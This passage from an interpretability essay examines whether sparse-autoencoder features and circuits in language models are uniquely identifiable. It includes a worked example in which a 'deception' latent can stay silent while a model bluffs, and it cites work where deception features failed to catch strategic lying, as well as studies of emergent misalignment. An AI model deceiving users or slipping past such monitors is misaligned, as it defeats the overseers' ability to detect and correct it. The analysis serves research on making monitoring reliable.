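Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero. This subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the model's activation, so it measures only the effect of the atom dᵢ. Liu and Deng ablated latents whose atoms pointed towards particular output tokens in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each with a latent that had no such token meaning but fired at the same position, using the same size of intervention. Ablating the latent with the token meaning changed the predicted token's score more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the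 model and layer. This is strong evidence that the atoms have the predicted effect on the output. As Liu and Deng acknowledge, it does not test what they infer about input tokens from the encoder rows.

### When a deception latent is silent

Suppose a company says that its model did not deceive a user, and its evidence is that a latent labelled "deception" stayed at zero throughout the conversation. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the model's direction for deception in general and c is its direction for bluffing in a negotiation. Bluffing always involves deception, so a bluff produces the activation p + c, while other deception produces p.

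This is the situation that leads to feature absorption, so the earlier family of equally accurate SAEs applies, with encoder rows p − tc and c and atoms p and tp + c for any t from 0 to 1. On a bluff, the deception latent has the activation

(p − tc) · (p + c) = 1 − t

The latent's activation on the same bluff can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1, with no change in reconstruction error. An alarm set at 0.5 would sound only if t is below 0.5. Testing the latent on other kinds of deception would not reveal the problem, because its activation on p is 1 for every t.

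For every t, the reconstruction of a bluff is p + c, and its inner product with the deception latent's atom is 1. A monitor that used this inner product would detect the bluff under all of these dictionaries, though it would also respond to unrelated features whose directions overlap with p. Another option is to check every latent whose atom has a large component along p. At t = 1, this would include the bluffing latent, which an automatic label might describe only as "negotiation".

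Even these measures depend on the SAE having captured p. The model might represent some kinds of deception in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or in another layer. It might also produce a false statement without representing it as deception.

The label on a latent gives little support to the company's inference. Labels usually come from texts that activate the latent, so a good label suggests that an active latent indicates deception. To infer honesty from an inactive latent, the company needs the converse, that deception nearly always activates the latent. Testing this would require a collection of known deceptions. If the latent activated on all 300 of 300 independent examples, the company could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1%, but only for deceptions like those in the sample.

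Something like this failure occurred in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), where features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The paper suggests that automatic labels may miss the relevant patterns, or that the deception may come from computation spread over many features. Absorption is a third possible explanation, and the result does not distinguish among the three.

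The company could more modestly claim that a detector with measured rates of misses and false alarms did not respond. This claim is about prediction and would hold even if another SAE had no deception latent.

### Plausible labels in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomized language models to test whether a convincing label shows that a latent is real. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Other versions kept the trained token embeddings or used the weights from before training began. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

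A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each SAE, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent. Its judgements were close to chance in the control. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones than the control did, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the results of the random and trained networks overlapped. The gap was larger in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

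In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, whereas latents in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring abstractness as well as explanation quality.

A possible defence of SAEs is that language already has sparse structure, because most words and concepts are rare, and a random network may largely preserve it. The SAE would then be describing something real, though simple. This may well be correct, but it means that a good label can describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

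Labels also cannot show that a dictionary is unique, because an explanation score compares a description with one latent's activations and does not depend on any other dictionary. An SAE with separate latents for "blue" and "square" and another with a single latent for "blue square" could both receive perfect scores. Labels can still be evidence against a dictionary whose latents are arbitrary mixtures, because those should be hard to describe, but they cannot be used to choose between two sets of describable features. Seed stability adds information, because it distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one in experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues.

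*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to social situations in a dead fish. It proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, stating their uncertainty and testing them against explicit alternatives. It also warns that causal analyses, like labels, can yield plausible explanations of random networks.

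### What causal tests add

Interventions, unlike labels, can show that the model's output depends on a latent's contribution, but they do not by themselves show that the latent is the right unit. In the bluff example, suppose a later layer measures deception as the inner product of its input with p. The total is 1, of which the deception latent supplies 1 − t and the bluffing latent supplies t.

When t = 0, ablating the deception latent removes the whole signal. When t = 1, ablating it has no effect, and ablating the bluffing latent removes the whole signal. Both experiments correctly measure the effects of their interventions, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about which latent the model uses. Ablating both latents removes a signal of 1 for every t, so the causal claim about the pair does not depend on t.

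Experiments on neurons show similar problems without an SAE. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, which the comparison with random neurons alone would not have revealed. Yavuz found no evidence that the 12 neurons carried information about the particular question.

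In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps. For a riddle about *The Lion King*, the intermediate answer was Simba and the final answer was Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the intermediate step made three models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. An experimenter who found only one of these subsets could have mistaken it for the mechanism.

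Causal tests are most useful when rival explanations predict different results. For example, an ordinary ablation of the bluffing latent does not test whether its effect comes from the shared p direction. Removing that direction from the latent's atom before ablating it, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", does test this.

### Whether circuits are identifiable

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), feature analysis describes activation vectors "in isolation". Explaining behaviour also requires circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a computation. Circuits have their own identifiability problem, so they may not settle which features are real.

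In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

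Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm instead of the circuit. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for places where each might be implemented. A match was perfect only if changing a value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always had the same effect. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this causal test, which is stricter than ablation, did not select one explanation.

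The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some reason to hope that models trained on many tasks are more constrained. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one candidate.

Language models provide similar evidence. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare tokens differed from those found with common ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they use separate mechanisms, because the connections specific to one set of tokens also helped on the others. The connections that most sets shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all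 but the smallest model. Repeated extractions with the same kind of tokens also produced different circuits, so Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction algorithm samples from an equivalence class of circuits.

Their tests can detect real differences. When they trained small networks on an artificial task with two rules that relied on different components, the same procedure found both the structural and the functional difference. They did not examine features inside components, so the result does not directly cover circuits made of SAE latents.

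*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some sets of connections with little overlap must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference between these outputs does not change the prediction.

Circuits built from SAE latents could vary because different dictionaries provide different nodes, as in the bluff example, where the contributions were 1 − t and t. They could also vary when the nodes are fixed, because several sets of connections may explain the output equally well.

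Méloux and colleagues question whether non-identifiability always matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, several explanations of a model can be equally good if they only have to predict or control its behaviour. But non-identifiability does matter for a safety argument that a model has no other route to some behaviour, because another valid circuit may be such a route.

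### How laboratories use SAE features

AI companies mostly describe using learned dictionaries for steering, prediction and finding hypotheses. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with SAE features and other interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places its analysis of model internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The assessment also draws on behavioural tests and monitoring of the model in use, so it does not rest on a dictionary alone.

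OpenAI researchers have used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that the method first selects the latents whose activations differ most between the models before and after that training. Because the same SAE is applied to both models, the comparison is meaningful even if the SAE is one of many possible ones.

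*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) uses an SAE to identify a "toxic persona" feature that controls the misbehaviour and helps to predict which models will show it. Both results can hold even if the dictionary is not unique. The finding that this feature has the strongest control depends more on the particular SAE, because another dictionary might contain a direction with a stronger effect.

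Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for judging methods on objective tasks connected to safety goals, and cites a case in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. On such a task, a researcher can measure whether an SAE helps, compared with probes and other simple baselines, without first deciding whether its latents are the model's own features.
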